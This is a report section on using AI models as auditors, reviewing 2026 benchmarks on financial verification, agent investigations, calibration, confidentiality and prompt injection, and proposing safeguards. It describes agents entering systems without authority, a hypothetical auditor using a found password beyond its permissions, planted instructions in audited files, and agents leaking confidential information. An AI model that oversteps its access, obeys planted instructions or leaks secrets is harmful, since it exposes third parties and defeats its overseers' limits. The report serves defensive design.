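*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested models on the annual accounts of 43 large American companies, both unaltered and with one number changed at a time so that, for example, the cash on the balance sheet no longer matched the cash flow statement. The models had to classify each set of accounts as consistent or inconsistent. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95 to 100 per cent of the unaltered accounts as wrong.

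The prompt was partly responsible, because it listed sums for the models to check even though the simplified accounts left out many smaller items. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got 18.2 billion dollars, and flagged a mismatch with the company's reported current assets of 35 billion. The sum was correct, but the simplified accounts didn't show the items that made up the difference. An auditor could make the same mistake whenever A's records are incomplete for an innocent reason.

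Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, caught all 62 altered accounts in the test and raised no false alarms. However, some of the altered numbers had conspicuous decimals, such as 534.66 in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model caught 79 per cent of the altered accounts and again raised no false alarms on the 43 clean ones. With so few clean accounts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.2 per cent. Two later models from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean set of accounts, so A and B can't assume that a newer version will be a better auditor.

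Panda also wrote an ordinary program with 15 fixed rules. It raised no false alarms and caught about half of the altered accounts, including every one in which two statements no longer matched. With 30 rules, it caught every altered account but also flagged every clean one, because the extra rules did not always hold in real accounts. As in the graph-colouring test, code is the better choice where the check is exact. A model is useful for the remaining cases, as long as a person looks at what it flags.

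These errors were easier to find than a deliberate fraud would be, because Panda changed only one number, which always left a contradiction with the others. A careful forger would change all the related numbers, as someone evidently did at Wirecard, where the deposits rose in step with the revenue.

### Investigating over many steps

Two tests from November 2026 come closer to an audit, because the model has to decide what to look up next. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to trace the money from 24 real cryptocurrency incidents. The agent began with a few known transfers and could search a public ledger for others, following the money through new accounts and currency conversions. On average, 80.8 per cent of the transfers it reported belonged to the case, and it found 59.7 per cent of those it should have reported.

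It did much worse in the three largest cases, each with more than 48,000 relevant transfers. It reported fewer than 2 per cent of them and had seen fewer than 2.5 per cent when it stopped. A limit of 50 search rounds probably contributed, but a disclosing organisation with a large archive could use up an auditor's budget in the same way.

In another case, a theft from a company called BadgerDAO, all 189 relevant transfers appeared in the agent's search results, but it reported only the one it had started with. This matters for the access statement, because a log showing that the auditor opened a file does not prove that it noticed what was in it. Some omissions in other cases were more reasonable. In one, 192 of the 193 transfers that the agent saw and left out had moved no money. Fu and colleagues ran each case only once, so the agent might have done better or worse on a second attempt.

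In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) simulated whole companies, with hundreds of thousands of logins, emails and file transfers, and hid 74 kinds of attack among them. They added innocent events that looked suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad. Agents running on GPT-5.5 identified 82 to 88 per cent of the addresses and other traces the attackers left, depending on how the researchers organised the agent. Between 28 and 39 per cent of the traces the agents reported were innocent. Tripling the number of suspicious but innocent events made little difference.

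The agents were worst at detecting slow frauds and insiders who used their own passwords. When an employee who had resigned downloaded files in bulk, the agents found only 50 to 66 per cent of the relevant events. This case is probably the closest match to the hospital case. A's engineers were allowed to open B's notes during the service contract, so their logins would look normal, and the breach would be in how they used the notes afterwards. Amouyal and colleagues work for a security company and have not yet finished comparing the agents with human investigators.

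In both tests, the agent received a first clue and could assume that something had happened, but a joint auditor would often have neither advantage. All the cases involved real or simulated wrongdoing, so the results don't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent organisation. No one withheld records from the agent either, because the ledger is public and the simulated companies did not resist.

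### Stating how sure it is

Present models do not always report their confidence accurately. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of about 98 per cent for nearly all its answers to a set of questions, but answered only about 82 per cent of the questions correctly. Both figures stayed almost the same when the researchers buried the evidence. The confidence reported by Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its actual accuracy, though slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

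An error of this size could reverse the result of an audit. In the earlier example, the auditor reported a breach whenever the probability of one was above 5 per cent. If it is 98 per cent sure there was no breach, it will clear A. But if it is right only 82 per cent of the time when it is that sure, the probability of a breach is 18 per cent, more than three times the limit.

Other models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models by the squared gap between their stated probabilities and the correct answers, so zero is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Instructions can also help. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether claims were faithful to their sources, which is close to part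 of an auditor's work. Every model became better calibrated when the prompt defined each level of confidence and told the model to look for reasons it might be wrong.

Error rates measured on invented files are a safer guide than the model's own percentage estimate, but only if Organisation A's real files are about as difficult as the invented ones.

### Keeping A's secrets

An auditor has to use confidential information without passing it on. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on workplace tasks that mixed information the recipient needed with information the recipient should not receive. Violation rates ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. Both models are now old, but later ones still disclose information they should withhold. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents built on eight models and found that they protected obvious identifiers, such as credit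 card numbers, far better than facts that are sensitive only in context, such as someone's preferences. The paper illustrates the problem with a leak by GPT-6 Astra.

Most of A's secrets are sensitive only in context. A failed experiment or an unusual way of cleaning data doesn't have a recognisable format, as a card number does, and a model might mention it because it helps explain an answer.

B could also try to get more information out of the auditor than the plan allows. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that many earlier secrecy tests do not include an opponent who probes for useful information, so their leak rates may be too low for an audit in which B can question the model. According to *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents become more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing other agents do so, so if five models vote on an answer, they should not be able to read each other's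 notes.

The output limit leaves little room for such leaks in the report to B, but the auditor still has to write to cloud hosts and data brokers. If each free-text enquiry had an independent 15.8 per cent chance of revealing a secret, there would be an 82 per cent chance of at least one leak in ten enquiries. A standard letter with blanks for a name and a date would avoid most of this risk.

### Does a model know when it is in a secure place?

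In the NDAI model from the start of this report, the seller's program reveals the whole invention because the TEE makes it safe to do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, examined whether language models behave this way. They took up the question after AI players of the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances, rather than more, when given the protection of a TEE.

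In the experiment, a model acted for an inventor and replied to a buyer's question about the invention. Bottazzi and Park tested ten models on ten inventions in four situations, five times each, which makes 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything:

| What the inventor's model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
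| It was in a TEE, with no way to check | 0.445 |
| It was in a TEE, and the hardware attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It was in a TEE, but the hardware attestation failed | 0.091 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40 to 99 per cent compared with the unchecked claim. A passed attestation increased disclosure in seven models and reduced it in three. Disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, but fell from 0.569 to 0.163 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

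The second half of that conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Bottazzi and Park used no real TEE, and the attestation was only a tool that returned "true" or "false", so the models never had a signature to verify. They also used disclosure as a measure of trust, but an inventor's model might trust the machine completely and still hold something back to get a better price.

The result may not matter much for the auditor, because ordinary code can verify the attestation and release A's files without relying on the model's assessment of the machine. It matters more if A uses its own AI agent to answer the auditor's requests. An unverified sentence about a TEE raised average disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest operator might get A's agent to disclose more just by claiming to be secure. Some agents might also disclose less after a genuine check, and the auditor would record what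 they withheld as refusals by A.

### Slanted documents and planted instructions

An organisation can mislead the auditor without forging anything. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 294 passages from the filings of companies that American regulators later disciplined for accounting misconduct. The passages were misleading because of what they emphasised or left out. For instance, a company might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it had recorded sales too early. GPT-5.5 flagged only 4.1 per cent of the passages, and the best model flagged 24.5 per cent.

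The true figures may be somewhat better, because some records contain placeholder text instead of a real passage. But the test has no honest passages, so a model could have scored 100 per cent by flagging everything. An experienced accountant might also have struggled to spot a misleading omission from the passage alone. In a separate task with 34 cases, the models could compare a company's explanation with its original and corrected figures, and they called the explanation misleading at least 97 per cent of the time. Every explanation in that task was misleading, so this is only weak evidence that corrected figures help.

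Prompt injection is a more direct threat. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) warns that legitimate case records can contain text written by an attacker. It describes a system for investigating credit card fraud. The system's evaluation covered 500 investigations but did not focus on resistance to attack. The danger is greater in a joint audit because A controls nearly everything the auditor reads.

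The defences described in *Loyal Agents* include giving an agent only the data its task requires, and filtering both what it reads and what it sends. In one study, a pair of filters reduced both successful attacks and leaks without making the agent worse at its task. An auditor can make only limited use of the first defence, because it doesn't know in advance which files will matter. Filtering could remove evidence along with the attack.

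Published attack success rates can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, adapting their attacks to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally published for most of them were close to zero. A could also adapt its attacks, so any rate measured with standard attacks is probably too low.

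They can limit the damage by dividing the work between two models. One model would read each file and fill in a fixed form, and ordinary code would pass only the form to the second model, which would reach the verdict. Text hidden in a file might corrupt the form for that file, but it could not reach the second model directly. A would still succeed if the corrupted file was the only evidence. People should therefore read a random selection of the files themselves, including some that the model considered harmless. A planted instruction is usually easy for a person to recognise, and finding one would be strong evidence against A.

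### Will the auditor stay where it is allowed?

Several times in 2026, AI companies' agents reached systems they had no authority to enter, including when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These incidents do not show how often an auditor would do the same. But even the companies that built the agents could not keep them within their permissions, so A has good reason not to rely on written instructions to restrict an auditor.

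An audit may make an AI model more tempted to use access it wasn't given, because the auditor's task is to find what organisation A has not shown it. For example, A might refuse to open cloud account 7, and the auditor might then find the password in an engineer's message. Using the password would probably settle whether A's claim is true, but it would also expose the secrets of another customer, which A was protecting, and the operator might have broken the law.

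A should therefore enforce the limits outside the model. All the auditor's connections could go through a gateway that gives read-only access to the systems listed in the plan and supplies the passwords itself. The model would have no working login to misuse, and it could not use a password it found in a message, because the gateway would not connect it to account 7. If the auditor needs to run something, such as repeating part of a training run, it should do so on a separate machine that cannot connect to A's systems. Each permission should expire when the audit ends.

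B has reason to worry about the same gateway, because A could use it to send the auditor to a staged environment. An independent engineer could inspect the gateway's settings, and both sides could keep copies of its log. A should be able to cut the connection in an emergency, but the access statement should list this as a refusal until A explains it.

The plan also needs a rule for evidence that the auditor obtained without permission. Letting B use it freely would give the operator a reason to leave the limits loose, but if nobody could use it, a dishonest A might benefit from the auditor's mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to send the evidence only to the arbitrator, who could order A to open the system properly. The operator would also have to pay for any harm to outsiders.

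### What a clean report is worth

B can now estimate how much to rely on a report of "no breach found". Suppose the auditor catches 79 per cent of breaches and raises no false alarms, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the rounded accounts, and 100 of 1,000 organisations in A's position have broken their promise. The auditor catches 79 of them and clears the other 21, along with the 900 that kept their promise. A report of "no breach found" is therefore wrong in 21 of 921 cases, or 2.3 per cent. If wrongly believing A costs B 19 million dollars, B's expected loss from believing A falls from 1.9 million dollars before the audit to about 430,000 after such a report.

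The result depends on how common breaches are and how many the auditor catches:

| Probability of a breach before the audit | Clean report wrong if the auditor catches 79% | If it catches 60% | If it catches 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 29.6% |

The last column shows an auditor that has hardly begun its search, like the agent in the largest cryptocurrency cases, so B learns almost nothing from its clean report.

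B should believe A only if the probability of a breach is below 5 per cent. If the probability before the audit was 1 per cent, B would have believed A without an audit. If it was 30 per cent, B should not believe A even after a clean report from the auditor that catches 79 per cent of breaches. A clean report from that auditor changes the right decision only if the starting probability is between 5 and about 20 per cent. For an auditor that catches 60 per cent of breaches, the range is 5 to about 12 per cent.

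False alarms barely affect how reliable a clean report is. If the auditor's false alarm rate were 8.2 per cent, the highest that Panda's results make plausible, a clean report would be wrong 2.5 per cent of the time instead of 2.3. But only 52 per cent of the auditor's alarms would then be correct, so a person would have to check each one before B acted on it. An auditor that flagged every organisation, as some models did with the clean accounts, would never issue a clean report.

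All of this assumes that A opened every system, that its records are genuine and that the auditor performs as well as it did in testing. A dishonest A will try to make the auditor perform worse. If A practises hiding breaches until the auditor catches only 40 per cent of breaches like its own, and the starting probability of a breach is 10 per cent, a clean report is wrong 6.3 per cent of the time and B should no longer accept it. A and B should therefore measure the catch rate on breaches that a hostile team has had time to disguise.

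### What present models could and could not answer

Human review can correct a model's false alarms fairly easily, because a person can look at whatever the model flagged. Misses are harder to correct, because the person doesn't know where to look. Present models are therefore most useful where a mistake would show up on inspection, or where the set of files is small enough for people to check a good sample of the rest:

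| Question | Could a present model answer it with human review? |
|---|---|
| Did A train on an unedited file from B? | Yes, for the systems A opened. Code matches the files, and a person checks the matches |
| Did A use a dataset with no recorded origin? | Yes. The model searches the records, and people check its findings and a sample of the rest |
| Does legal privilege protect every document a litigant withheld? | Probably, if lawyers decide the doubtful cases and sample the others |
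| Did A train on summaries or invented notes made from B's files? | Only a yes, once an expert has confirmed it. A no would be weak evidence |
| Did A use B's notes to choose between versions of a model? | Not yet. The evidence may look like ordinary work by people with valid access |
| Is A's explanation of its financial results fair? | Not yet, unless the auditor has independent figures to compare it with |

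For the hospital claim as a whole, B could act on a breach that the auditor found and a person confirmed. B could rely on a clean report only if it already had good reason to think a breach was unlikely.
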